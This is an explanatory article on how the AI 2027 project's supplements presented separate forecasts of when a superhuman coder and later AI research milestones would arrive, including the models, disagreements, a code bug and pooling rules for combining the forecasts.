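# Showing Separate Forecasts Instead of One Consensus in AI Timelines Work

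## What AI 2027's supplements showed and how to read them

Forecasts of AI timelines estimate when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters who look at the same evidence often differ by years, so anyone publishing several forecasts has to choose between printing each one and merging them into a single date. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) mostly printed them separately for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over the coding work of a leading AI company in March 2027. In the more pessimistic of its two endings, superintelligence follows by December.

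Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, was a governance researcher at OpenAI before he founded the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that produced the scenario. His co-author Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content with them, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in livelier prose. AI Futures Project's *About Us* credits Nikola Jurkovic as co-author of the forecast of when AI would automate coding, but he did not write the scenario. He was then at Harvard and a part-time intern at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. The remaining forecasts came from FutureSearch, a company founded by Dan Schwarz and Lawrence Philips. In a press release, FutureSearch (2025) described itself as a startup that uses AI to make the best human forecasters more accurate, and said it had contributed five forecasts.

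Several research supplements accompanied the story, and two of them contain the forecasts discussed here. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when AI would automate coding, and *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimated how fast progress would go after that. Neither supplement determined the dates in the story. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland said they mainly explained the team's reasoning, since moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting.

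### The timelines table

The timelines supplement forecasts when a superhuman coder (SC) will arrive. Under Lifland and Jurkovic's definition, a company with an SC can use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent must, on average, finish the coding tasks of AI research thirty times faster than the company's best engineer. These tasks do not include choosing which experiments to run.

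Each forecaster gave a probability distribution over possible dates for SC. The published table reduces each distribution to its median and the two ends of its 80% interval. The median is the date that the forecaster thinks SC is equally likely to come before or after. The interval, shown in brackets below, runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, so the forecaster gives SC a 10% chance of coming before it and a 10% chance of coming after it.

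| April 2025 forecast of SC | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch (three people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon-extension model | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps model | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All-things-considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The bottom row gives the forecasters' final views. Lifland's median for SC was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would come after 2050. Jurkovic's median was two years earlier, but their 90th-percentile dates were more than ten years apart, a larger disagreement that the medians alone don't show. Because "after 2050" could mean 2051 or 2200, the table can't show whether Lifland or FutureSearch had the longer tail.

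No median in the bottom row is 2027, the year in the scenario's title. That year was the mode, or the single most likely year. Forecasts of arrival dates usually have a long late tail, because the event cannot happen in the past but might happen very late, and this tail puts the median after the mode. In the launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's own median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario, and that others in the group had later medians. He suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues did not add a similar warning to the front page until November 2025.

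Kokotajlo has no column in the table, and Lifland is the only forecaster in it who co-wrote the scenario, so it is a mistake to cite 2028, 2030 and 2033 as the medians of AI 2027's authors.

The FutureSearch column already combines three people's forecasts, and the table gives neither the individual forecasts nor the rule used to combine them. A range from 2027 to after 2050 might mean that each person held about that range, or that they held narrower ranges around different years. Readers should treat these two cases differently, but they can't tell from the column which one applies. AI 2027 therefore kept its forecasters only partly separate, showing two individuals' forecasts beside a small group's combined forecast without showing the disagreements within that group. The group also changed between estimates. Three people contributed to the headline column, two to the firm's more detailed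 estimates, and three or four to its takeoff figures.

Lifland and Jurkovic did not say why they printed separate columns instead of one combined date, which would have been easier to quote. The closest thing to a reason is on the scenario's front page, where Kokotajlo and colleagues argued that concrete predictions, together with public disagreement from others, make it possible to check years later who was right. That is a decent argument for showing individual forecasts, but they made it to defend writing a detailed scenario, and nobody on the project seems to have applied it to the table.

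The three columns also rest on a common model, so they are not separate readings of the evidence. The AI Futures Project thanked FutureSearch for "independent forecasting", and the firm did reach its own numbers. But according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), its forecasters heard Kokotajlo and Lifland explain their models in Berkeley and then produced "our own adaptations" of them. The firm also used the same range as Lifland for one of the main inputs. If the common model leaves out something important, all three columns are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

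### Within-model and all-things-considered forecasts

The top two rows of the table are within-model forecasts, which are a model's outputs when it is run with a forecaster's own inputs. The time-horizon-extension model starts from METR's measurements of the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI systems can complete with a given reliability. That length had been doubling every few months, and the model extends the trend until it reaches the length that a forecaster thinks SC requires.

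The benchmarks-and-gaps model first estimates when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks on which METR has compared AI systems with human experts. It then adds time for each difficulty the benchmark leaves out, such as very large codebases or work without automatic feedback. In both models, the forecaster supplies a range for most inputs, and a simulation draws from those ranges repeatedly. The probability of SC arriving by a given date is the share of runs in which it has arrived by then.

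Simulated forecasts still depend on judgment. Lifland's median estimate of the task length SC would require on METR's scale was ten years of human work, while Jurkovic's was about six weeks. Yet the time-horizon-extension model gave both of them a median of 2027, in large part because it allows doublings to get faster. Lifland's requirement takes about six more doublings than Jurkovic's. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, their central estimate, six doublings add more than two years. But both also gave a large probability (45% for Lifland, 40% for Jurkovic) to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, in which case the extra doublings add only about eight months. The forecasts differ more at the late end of their intervals, which is 2039 for Lifland and 2033 for Jurkovic.

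An all-things-considered forecast is the forecaster's final view, after adjusting for what the models leave out. Lifland and Jurkovic gave geopolitics and macroeconomics as examples of these outside factors. Their benchmarks-and-gaps model assumed no large catastrophe and no slowdown, whether governments imposed it or companies chose it. In the caption to their headline chart, they also ruled out serious supply-chain disruption. A within-model date therefore assumes that nothing of that kind gets in the way.

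The forecasters' adjustments moved all three medians later, from 2028 to 2030 for Lifland, from 2027 to 2028 for Jurkovic and from 2032 to 2033 for FutureSearch. Schwarz, FutureSearch's chief executive, gave three main reasons for the firm's shift in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, a post written soon after publication. Governments might intervene or a crisis such as an invasion of Taiwan might break out, the leading companies might stumble, and they might not make a superhuman coder their top priority. The model had assumed that disruptions very similar to the first kind would not happen.

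Jurkovic's adjustment moved his median a year later but moved the late end of his interval earlier, from 2044 to 2040, which is between the figures from his two models. He seems to have blended the models as well as allowing for problems outside them.

The table's use of whole years distorts some of these differences. Schwarz gave FutureSearch's median as January 2032 within the model and November 2033 all things considered. Those dates are 22 months apart, although the table shows a one-year shift and Schwarz also wrote of about a year. Lifland's benchmarks-and-gaps median was December 2028, three years and one month before FutureSearch's within-model median, but the table shows a gap of four years.

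The distinction between the two kinds of forecast matters most for the headline chart, which is what people remember. By Schwarz's account, the chart showed within-model curves. FutureSearch had also drawn its all-things-considered curve, with a November 2033 median, but that curve did not appear on the AI 2027 site. The table did list 2033 in its last row, but someone who looked only at the chart came away with earlier dates than any of the forecasters believed, and with much more probability on 2027.

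FutureSearch, one of the original forecasters, later mixed up the two kinds of median. Looking back after a year, it gave its original forecast as 2032, which was its within-model median, and compared that with Jurkovic's all-things-considered median of 2028. FutureSearch's own all-things-considered median was 2033. The one-year difference is small compared with the width of the intervals, but this kind of mistake makes a forecast look too early, because every within-model median here was earlier than the matching all-things-considered one.

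### The takeoff supplement

Takeoff is the period from SC to superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast it assuming that SC arrives in March 2027, as in the story, and that the computing power available for training does not grow afterwards. They set two milestones along the way. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, faster and in many copies. A superintelligent AI researcher is far better than the best human at that job.

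For each step, AI 2027 estimates how long human researchers would need without AI help and how many times faster AI would make the work. It puts the human-only time from SC to SAR at about four years, with a 15% chance that the first SC would already be a SAR. It estimates that SC would speed up the research fivefold and SAR twenty-fivefold. Four years of work takes about 0.8 years at five times the normal pace, but the pace keeps rising along the way, so the simulation gave a median of only 0.3 years.

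There are no columns for Kokotajlo and Lifland here. According to a footnote, each chose some of the parameters because they had no time to estimate every one independently. The footnote adds that the result is closer to Kokotajlo's view than to Lifland's, though both found the overall distributions plausible. Lifland similarly recalled on AXRP that Kokotajlo had ideas about some of the human-only times, which Lifland extrapolated to further milestones.

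For most parameters, only one of the two men wrote down a number. The resulting forecast is therefore neither an individual's nor an aggregate, which would need at least two complete forecasts, and readers cannot tell how far apart the two men were. One disagreement does appear in another footnote. It concerns a step in estimating SAR's effect, which is how much faster research would go if everyone at the company worked thirty times faster with the same computers. Kokotajlo and Lifland used a factor of 7. Lifland wanted about 10 because AI systems do not sleep, but Kokotajlo preferred to leave it at 7. There may have been other differences of this size that nobody had time to find.

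FutureSearch's aggregates stand beside the joint forecast for the first two steps.

| Step | Kokotajlo and Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR, calendar time | 0.3 years (0 to 0.95) | 0.55 years (0 to 2.1), four people |
| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher, human-only time | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 11.5 years (1.75 to 27), three people |
| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher, calendar time | 0.3 years (0.04 to 56) | 1 year (0.1 to 2.1), three people |

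FutureSearch's median and 90th percentile for the first step were both later than Kokotajlo and Lifland's. For the second step, FutureSearch thought humans alone would need less time, 11.5 years against 19, but expected the step to take about three times as long on the calendar. It must therefore have expected much less help from AI. Dividing the human-only median by the calendar median gives a rough speed-up of about 12 for FutureSearch and about 60 for Kokotajlo and Lifland. Readers could not have learned from the calendar figures alone that FutureSearch expected a shorter human-only time but a smaller speed-up from AI.

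The intervals for the second step differ even more than the medians. FutureSearch had the later median, 1 year against 0.3, and by far the earlier 90th percentile, 2.1 years against 56. The long tail on the other side comes from the way Kokotajlo and Lifland modelled diminishing returns. They supposed that the field would have built up ten years' worth of research effort by the time AI matched a company's median researcher, and that humans would need a further *y* years to get from there to SAR. The next step, they assumed, takes twice as many doublings of the accumulated effort. If S = 10 + *y* is the effort accumulated at SAR, the human-only time for the next step is

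S³/100 − S years.

Because of the cube, modest uncertainty about *y* produces very large uncertainty about the answer. Their median for *y*, 5 years, gives an answer of 19 years. The ends of their 80% interval for *y*, 1 and 25 years, give 2.3 and 394 years, close to the range they published.

The 56-year figure is doubtful because it does not fit the rest of the supplement. If one run in ten needed more than 56 years for this step alone, the 90th percentile for the arrival of a superintelligent AI researcher could not fall before 2083, but the supplement's table of dates puts it at 2034. Also, with AI speeding research up at least 25-fold, 380 years of human-only work would take at most about 15 years. If the speed-up climbs steadily to the 250-fold that Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed for the end of the step, the work would take about six years, which agrees well with 2034.

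FutureSearch has the shorter tail either way, at 2.1 years against 6 or 56. So "slower" and "faster" are poor labels for these forecasters unless one says which part of the distribution is meant. FutureSearch is slower in the typical case, but Kokotajlo and Lifland gave more weight to the possibility that the step could take five years.

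## Collecting separate forecasts that can be compared

Two forecasters can give different dates for the superhuman coder (SC) milestone because they disagree about AI, or only because they answered different questions. To keep the question the same, an organiser should first fix one definition of the milestone and one set of conditions, then agree with the forecasters on a model divided into parts. Each forecaster estimates every part and writes down a reason. The organiser runs the model separately with each forecaster's inputs, and each forecaster adjusts their own result for what the model leaves out. AI 2027's benchmarks-and-gaps model followed all these steps, with slips at several.

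### One milestone and one set of conditions

The definition of SC sets the number of AI agents, their speed and their share of the company's computing power, so two people are unlikely to imagine different systems. Lifland and Jurkovic also specified that the date to forecast is when the leading company has SC internally. They expected companies' internal systems to be between a week and six months ahead of their public ones by then. If they hadn't specified internal systems, two people who agreed about everything else could have given dates six months apart.

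Terms inside the model need the same care. An AI system's time horizon, the task length that METR measures, depends on whose working time is used. The benchmarks-and-gaps model uses the time of top experts, while the time-horizon-extension model uses that of the people METR recruited, who are slower. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* suggests that switching from experts to METR's recruits would make a system's horizon perhaps five times longer. The supplement had not explained the difference, and its authors apologised for the confusion in a note added in December 2025.

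### The benchmarks-and-gaps model

The model starts from the date when AI saturates RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the benchmark's seven tasks and set saturation at a score of 1.5, which they thought was about what the best human would average with eight hours per task. The top AI score in April 2025 was about 0.6. Extrapolating a curve fitted to past scores gave a saturation date in 2026, but the forecasters used it only as a guide and chose their own ranges. Lifland and FutureSearch gave an 80% interval from September 2025 to January 2031. Jurkovic's 80% interval ended in November 2026.

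The forecasters then estimated the size of seven gaps between saturating RE-Bench and reaching SC. Each gap ends at a milestone strictly harder than the one before, so AI has to cross them in order. The table gives each median estimate in months of progress at the 2024 pace. FutureSearch's figures combine two people's estimates.

| Gap | What AI can do once it has crossed the gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
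|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long software projects, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Complex codebases | The same, changing over 20,000 lines in files that total over 500,000 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without feedback | The same, from a vague description and without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | The same, across several codebases that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
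| Specialization | The exact projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | The same, with 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Unknown difficulties | Everything else that SC requires | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The simulation produces a date by drawing a size for each gap, adding them up and converting the total into calendar time. Algorithmic progress speeds up as AI approaches SC, reaching 8.5 times its normal rate in Lifland's median estimate and 5.5 times in Jurkovic's. But growth in computing power halves from 2029, and the human contribution to research slows from about 2028. Jurkovic and Lifland published the code in *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations* with a single file for a forecaster's inputs, so anyone can run it with other numbers.

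The sums in the last row are useful for comparing columns, but they are not the forecasters' median totals. Suppose two gaps are each equally likely to take 1, 3 or 18 months. Each has a median of 3 months, so the medians add up to 6. If the gaps are independent, the median total is 19 months, because there is a 5 in 9 chance that at least one gap takes 18. If the two gaps were always the same length, the median total would be 6 months. Lifland and Jurkovic drew their gaps with a correlation of 0.7, so their median totals are probably somewhat larger than the sums.

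Several of FutureSearch's medians also don't match its 80% intervals. For every gap except the first, the model uses a lognormal distribution, whose median is the geometric mean of the two ends of its 80% interval. Lifland's and Jurkovic's medians all follow this rule, but FutureSearch's interval for working without feedback, 1.7 to 58 months, implies a median of about 10 months, not the 18.3 listed. If the simulation built FutureSearch's distributions from its intervals, the medians would add up to about 59 months, and its difference from Lifland would halve. The 37 months between FutureSearch's and Lifland's within-model dates fit the printed medians better. Anyone who collects a median and an interval from each person should check that the model can reproduce both.

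### Where FutureSearch and Lifland disagreed

FutureSearch's sum is 32 months longer than Lifland's. Its larger estimates for feedback, unknown difficulties, codebases, and cost and speed add 36 months, and its shorter time-horizon gap subtracts about five. The first four gaps are therefore the cruxes. News that time horizons were growing faster than expected might bring every forecast's date forward, but it would do little to settle this disagreement, since FutureSearch already gave the shortest time-horizon gap of the three.

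Schwarz called feedback FutureSearch's biggest crux. AI developers train their systems with scores from human raters, models that imitate those raters, or automatic tests. Schwarz argued that if a software task takes a person six months, and researchers need that long to produce an example or check an answer, they can hardly build an AI that does such tasks in much less time. FutureSearch also wrote that AI agents on RE-Bench had called the scoring function about ten times as often as human experts did. The firm expected real projects to involve dozens of people whose goals are unclear and keep changing.

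Lifland thought that an AI system able to complete long projects with feedback would already have most of the skills for vaguer ones, because long projects contain many vague sub-tasks. But he had doubts, because progress on easily scored benchmarks had repeatedly surprised him while the effect on real work had been smaller than he would have expected. His interval for the gap between the two abilities ran from 0.8 to 45 months, and FutureSearch's median was well inside it.

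Neither argument establishes a specific number. Schwarz's example supports a minimum of about six months, but that is Lifland's median, and FutureSearch's own interval begins far below it. Jurkovic came closest to a measurement. In METR's data on tasks longer than an hour, AI systems reached their best success rate on the messier tasks seven months after reaching the same rate on the cleaner ones. On shorter tasks, the lag was 15 months. Both figures fall between Lifland's median and FutureSearch's, but the tasks were far shorter than the month-long projects in the model.

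Lifland made his forecast for complex codebases by extrapolating a trend. He treated the larger codebase as roughly a fourfold increase in size, or two doublings, and allowed three months for each doubling. He then halved the total from six months to three because nothing else about the task would get harder. FutureSearch doubted that the trend would continue that far. According to Schwarz, the firm thought changing 20,000 lines in a codebase of 500,000 was a different sort of task from making a small change. It might require new training methods and artificial examples of good large changes, which could be slow to produce.

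The two sides may not have been estimating quite the same thing. The published milestone requires 500,000 lines, but FutureSearch's written reasons refer to 100,000, as does Lifland's explanation of his estimate for parallel projects. Perhaps the team raised the threshold after collecting some of the estimates. An organiser who changes a milestone should ask everyone to estimate it again.

On cost and speed, Schwarz wrote that FutureSearch expected the price of AI output to fall about tenfold a year, whereas Lifland and Jurkovic had relied on the roughly fiftyfold fall measured by the research group Epoch. The forecasters' second-largest difference, about nine months, was over unknown difficulties, and they left it almost unexplained. Schwarz named communication between agents as the leading candidate, since a team of agents has to divide up a project and combine the results. The supplement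 doesn't mention this. Its entry for FutureSearch's estimate repeats the text on feedback word for word, and Lifland and Jurkovic gave no reasons for theirs.

Schwarz's own comparison gives slightly different figures because he averaged Lifland's and Jurkovic's forecasts into one "AI Futures" estimate. Averaging makes the feedback difference 14 months instead of 12 and hides that Lifland's estimate was twice Jurkovic's. The two also disagreed about the model's first step, RE-Bench saturation, where their 90th percentiles were more than four years apart.

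### How independent the columns are

Lifland's and Jurkovic's columns share judgments as well as a model. Both forecasters put the codebase gap at three months, with the same interval, and Jurkovic gave his reason as "the same as Eli's", so the two entries reflect one judgment. For cost and speed, Jurkovic "basically" agreed with Lifland's reasoning but added his own price comparisons. They also used the same interval for the time horizon AI needs to cross the first gap, the same estimate of how fast horizons were doubling in March 2025, and nearly the same probabilities that the doublings would speed up or slow down.

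FutureSearch's gap estimates show that it was more independent of Lifland than Jurkovic was, but it still adopted the model, the list of gaps and their order, and Lifland's range for RE-Bench saturation. There was also a personal overlap, since the AI Futures Project thanked Tolga Bilge both as one of FutureSearch's forecasters and as a reviewer of the scenario.

A shared method lets readers compare the columns gap by gap, so an organiser shouldn't try to eliminate shared methods entirely. But sharing a method also makes agreement weaker evidence. If three people use the same saturation model and get similar dates, the agreement may only reflect what that model implies.

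### Errors the columns had in common

A programming bug shows how a shared model can mislead every forecaster at once. The simulation multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by a factor that rises as AI improves. In the supplement's example, the factor is 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at SC. Lifland meant the code to interpolate only the part above 1, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5, so that halfway to SC the factor would be

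1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87.

The code interpolated the whole factor instead, which gave √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. At that point simulated algorithmic progress ran 64% faster than Lifland intended, and SC arrived too early.

The bug came to light through a critique published in June 2025 by titotal, a pseudonymous physicist. Running the model backwards, titotal found that it gave factors below 1 for earlier years, as if AI had been slowing research down. The AI Futures Project disclosed in December that fixing the bug would have moved the model's median about nine months later.

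The team measured the nine-month figure on the time-horizon-extension model with Lifland's inputs. FutureSearch had no forecast from that model, so the figure does not apply equally to every column. Lifland and Jurkovic also attached the correction to their description of the benchmarks-and-gaps model, which uses the same interpolation. The bug therefore very probably made all three within-model dates too early, but adding nine months to FutureSearch's date would not reliably correct it.

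The bug could affect the all-things-considered dates only through the forecasters' judgment, because those dates did not come straight from the code. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which introduced a replacement model, Lifland explained that he had set his final median later than his model's because of "unknown unknowns" and was glad he had. This is a good argument for the last step of the procedure, since it lets a forecaster who does not trust a model allow for mistakes that nobody has found yet.

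titotal also objected to assumptions that the forecasters shared. One was the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite on that date whether AI starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds, which titotal thought absurd. Lifland replied that a lower starting point should come with a slower first doubling, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. He also argued that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so growth must eventually outpace an exponential. By then he thought that he should have given this possibility more than 45%.

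That reply answers the nanosecond example but does not justify the 10%. Lifland later estimated how much harder some doublings are than others, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. His answers implied a reduction of about 7% per doubling between hours and weeks, and about 30% between weeks and years. He concluded that the function was too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones. Comparing his column with Jurkovic's could not have revealed the problem, since both had used a fixed 10%.

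titotal saw no purpose in the RE-Bench step either, and the team basically agreed, blaming time pressure. A related complaint was that the model shortened the doubling time after saturation even in runs where it was supposed to stay constant. The team conceded the point but said that the time-horizon part didn't matter much in this model. That is hard to square with the table, where it is the largest gap for both Lifland and Jurkovic. In a run with constant doublings, going back from the model's median of three months to the original 4.5 would make the gap half as long again.

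The forecasters were unaware of one of the assumptions they shared. The AI Futures Project later admitted that the April model treated further improvements in software as no harder to find than earlier ones. Lifland corrected this in May 2025, after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. The correction pushed his median later by 13 months in the time-horizon-extension model and by eight months in the benchmarks-and-gaps model.

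Together, the corrections moved Lifland's time-horizon-extension median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut his probability of SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. He and Jurkovic had originally agreed on 2027, and anyone who took that agreement as a sign that the date was reliable would have missed a possible error of more than two years.

The spread between forecasters understates the total uncertainty because it shows how much the answer changes when people put different numbers into the same model, but not how much it would change with a different model. Each forecaster's own interval covers more of the uncertainty, though titotal argued that even those intervals were too narrow, and the team agreed "to some extent". An organiser who wants the columns to reflect doubts about the model should recruit at least one person who uses another method.

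### Checks for a reader

A reader of separate forecasts can test how comparable they are with a few checks, which the April 2025 supplement makes unusually easy:

- Rebuild an estimate from its written reason. Lifland got his feedback gap by multiplying three ranges. The first was 1 to 18 months for the loss of Best-of-K, a technique in which AI makes many attempts and keeps the highest-scoring one. He thought this was 5% to 50% of the way to tasks that are very hard to score, and that AI would already have covered 50% to 90% of the distance by crossing earlier gaps. The supplement says to multiply by 2 to 10 in the middle step, but only 2 to 20 produces the published interval, so the slip seems to be in the text and not in the estimate.
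- See whether the number follows from the reason at all. Jurkovic's calculation for the same gap gives 12 to 24 months, half of which he expected AI to have covered already. That leaves 6 to 12 months, yet his median is 3. He may have had further reasons, since he called the number mostly an intuitive guess, but a reader can't tell what they were.
- Compare the dates of the columns. The supplement now includes a May 2025 update in which Lifland's benchmarks-and-gaps median is March 2030. Jurkovic and FutureSearch have no updated figures. Setting Lifland's new date beside their old ones would mix up differences of opinion with changes to the model.
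- Swap one input at a time. Running Lifland's numbers with FutureSearch's feedback gap, for example, would show how many months of calendar time that disagreement is worth. This is a better way to rank cruxes than subtracting medians, because it takes account of the long tails and of the speed-up from AI.

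## Combining the forecasts, and when not to

Anyone can merge comparable forecasts into an aggregate, a single forecast that represents those of several people. AI 2027 gives no aggregate of its forecasters' three columns, so a reader who wants one has to choose a rule for combining them and decide how much weight to give each.

### Three pooling rules

Statisticians have proposed many such rules, and *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) classifies and reviews them. People mostly use three of them to combine forecasts of a date. In the formulas below, Fᵢ(t) is forecaster i's probability that the milestone has arrived by date t, and fᵢ(t) is the matching probability density, which is highest at the most likely date. Qᵢ(p) is the date at which the forecaster's probability reaches p, so Qᵢ(0.5) is the median. The weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1.

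A linear pool averages the forecasters' probabilities for each date:

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t)

A logarithmic pool takes the weighted geometric mean of their densities and multiplies it by a constant c, so that the total probability is 1:

f(t) = c × f₁(t)^w₁ × … × fₙ(t)^wₙ

Quantile averaging takes the average of their dates at each percentile:

Q(p) = w₁Q₁(p) + … + wₙQₙ(p)

The rules give different results when forecasters disagree. Suppose one forecaster is almost sure that SC will arrive around 2028, and another is almost sure of 2040. With equal weights, a linear pool has a hump at each date and very little probability in between. Quantile averaging produces a single hump around 2034, a date both forecasters consider nearly impossible. A logarithmic pool does the same if the two forecasts are bell curves of equal width. If one curve is narrower, the hump moves towards the more confident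 forecaster.

The sensible way to combine forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. *Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) explains that a linear pool fits the case where one forecaster is right and nobody knows which. Each forecaster's weight is then the chance that they are the right one. A geometric mean fits the case where everyone estimates the same true value with some random error. People who disagree about how AI progress works are closer to the first case.

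In a logarithmic pool, one forecaster who gives a year zero probability rules it out for the whole group, which could happen by accident if no simulation runs landed in that year. Quantile averaging can fail when a forecaster thinks the milestone may never arrive, because someone who gives "never" a 15% chance has no 90th-percentile date to average. A linear pool handles both cases but needs each forecaster's full probability curve. From AI 2027's table alone, a reader can average the final medians, which gives 2030, but not 90th percentiles listed as "after 2050".

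The linear pool also has a flaw. Forecasters are calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, showed that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is not itself calibrated. Suppose an event has even odds, and two people each have an independent clue that is right 80% of the time. If both clues point to the event, each person says 80%, and so does the average. But the true chance is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%, because the second clue is further evidence for the event.

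Extremizing corrects for this by pushing a pooled probability away from 50%. Squaring the odds turns 80% into 94%. But if both people had seen the same clue, 80% would have been right, and extremizing would have made the forecast overconfident. AI 2027's columns share a model and several inputs, so there is little reason to extremize them.

### A worked example

The curves in this example are an illustration, not the published ones. Let the time from January 2025 to SC be lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1.2 on the log scale. Medians of 3, 5 and 8 years then roughly reproduce the all-things-considered intervals of Jurkovic, Lifland and FutureSearch. For a forecaster with median m, the chance of SC within three years, by the end of 2027, is

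Φ(ln(3/m) / 1.2),

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This gives 50% for Jurkovic, 34% for Lifland and 21% for FutureSearch.

Because the three curves have the same width on the log scale, their logarithmic pool is another lognormal whose median is the geometric mean of the three medians, or 4.9 years with equal weights. Quantile averaging gives a median equal to their ordinary mean, 5.3 years. The table shows the pooled chance of SC by the end of 2027 under three sets of weights.

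| Rule | One share per column | Half to FutureSearch, a quarter each to the others | One share per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 35% | 31% | 29% |
| Logarithmic pool | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Quantile averaging | 32% | 28% | 26% |

Changing the rule for combining the forecasts moves the probability by about three percentage points. Counting FutureSearch as three people instead of one moves it by five or six. The choice of forecaster matters most, since replacing Jurkovic with FutureSearch lowers the probability by 29 points.

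The pooling rule matters little here because each forecaster is so uncertain. On the log scale, differences between their medians account for only a tenth of the linear pool's variance, and the rest is uncertainty within each forecast. If the medians stayed the same but each forecast had a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 1.2, the linear pool would give 17% and the other two rules less than 1%. The choice of rule therefore needs careful thought when confident forecasters disagree, but with forecasts like AI 2027's, the time is better spent on choosing the weights.

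A forecast's weight should depend on how much independent information it adds. Giving each column an equal share, the obvious default, makes each of FutureSearch's three people count for a third as much as Jurkovic. Giving each person an equal share assumes that the three added as much information as three separate forecasters would have, and the column gives no way to check that. Hammitt and Shlyakhter warned that experts who share a literature may together know little more than one of them does. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* similarly concludes that advice from highly correlated sources is unlikely to improve accuracy.

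Lifland and Jurkovic shared several estimates, and the middle column of the table counts them as one forecaster and FutureSearch as another. That column seems the most defensible of the three, though this is only a rough judgment.

### The evidence for combining

The general evidence favours combining forecasts. In a 1989 review of the research, *Combining forecasts*, Clemen concluded that combining several forecasts can substantially improve accuracy, and that simple methods often work reasonably well compared with complex ones. Combining helps mainly because people's errors in different directions partly cancel out.

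Even on a single question, the error of an equally weighted linear pool is also never larger than the forecasters' average error, if error is measured as the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). The pool's error equals the forecasters' average error minus the variance of their probabilities, which is never negative.

In the worked example, the variance of the forecasts is 0.014. If SC arrives by the end of 2027, the pool's error will be 0.426, compared with an average of 0.440 for the individual forecasters. If it doesn't, the figures will be 0.121 and 0.135. So pooling is slightly better on average than picking a forecaster at random. But if SC doesn't arrive in time, two of the three forecasters will have lower errors than the pool.

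Some recent evidence on AI questions comes from a survey by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, using the median answer to each question as the aggregate.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
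| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Errors in the FrontierMath forecasts partly cancelled out when the forecasts were combined. The median forecast was about 30% too low before OpenAI announced o3, which scored far higher than earlier models, and about 10% too high afterwards. The combined forecast was within a point of the outcome.

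Most of the revenue forecasts were too low. Many forecasters who explained their answers expected revenue to grow two- or threefold in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Only 58% of the individual 80% intervals for revenue contained the true figure, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified. Adding more forecasters who extrapolated in the same way would not have corrected the underestimate.

Epoch AI compared the median with the outcomes, not with the individual forecasters. Its review therefore shows that an aggregate can be accurate about AI benchmarks a year ahead, but not that it was more accurate than most of the forecasters in it. The older, more general research is better evidence for that claim.

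These results are hard to apply to the date of SC. The best forecasts in the survey were for benchmarks with recent scores to extrapolate, and only a year ahead. There are no past superhuman coders to extrapolate from, and forecasters will see the outcome only once, perhaps many years from now. A group can also be right about every benchmark and wrong about SC because it misjudges how much benchmark scores mean for real work. According to Epoch AI, this question is a crucial disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that the most important advances are decades away.

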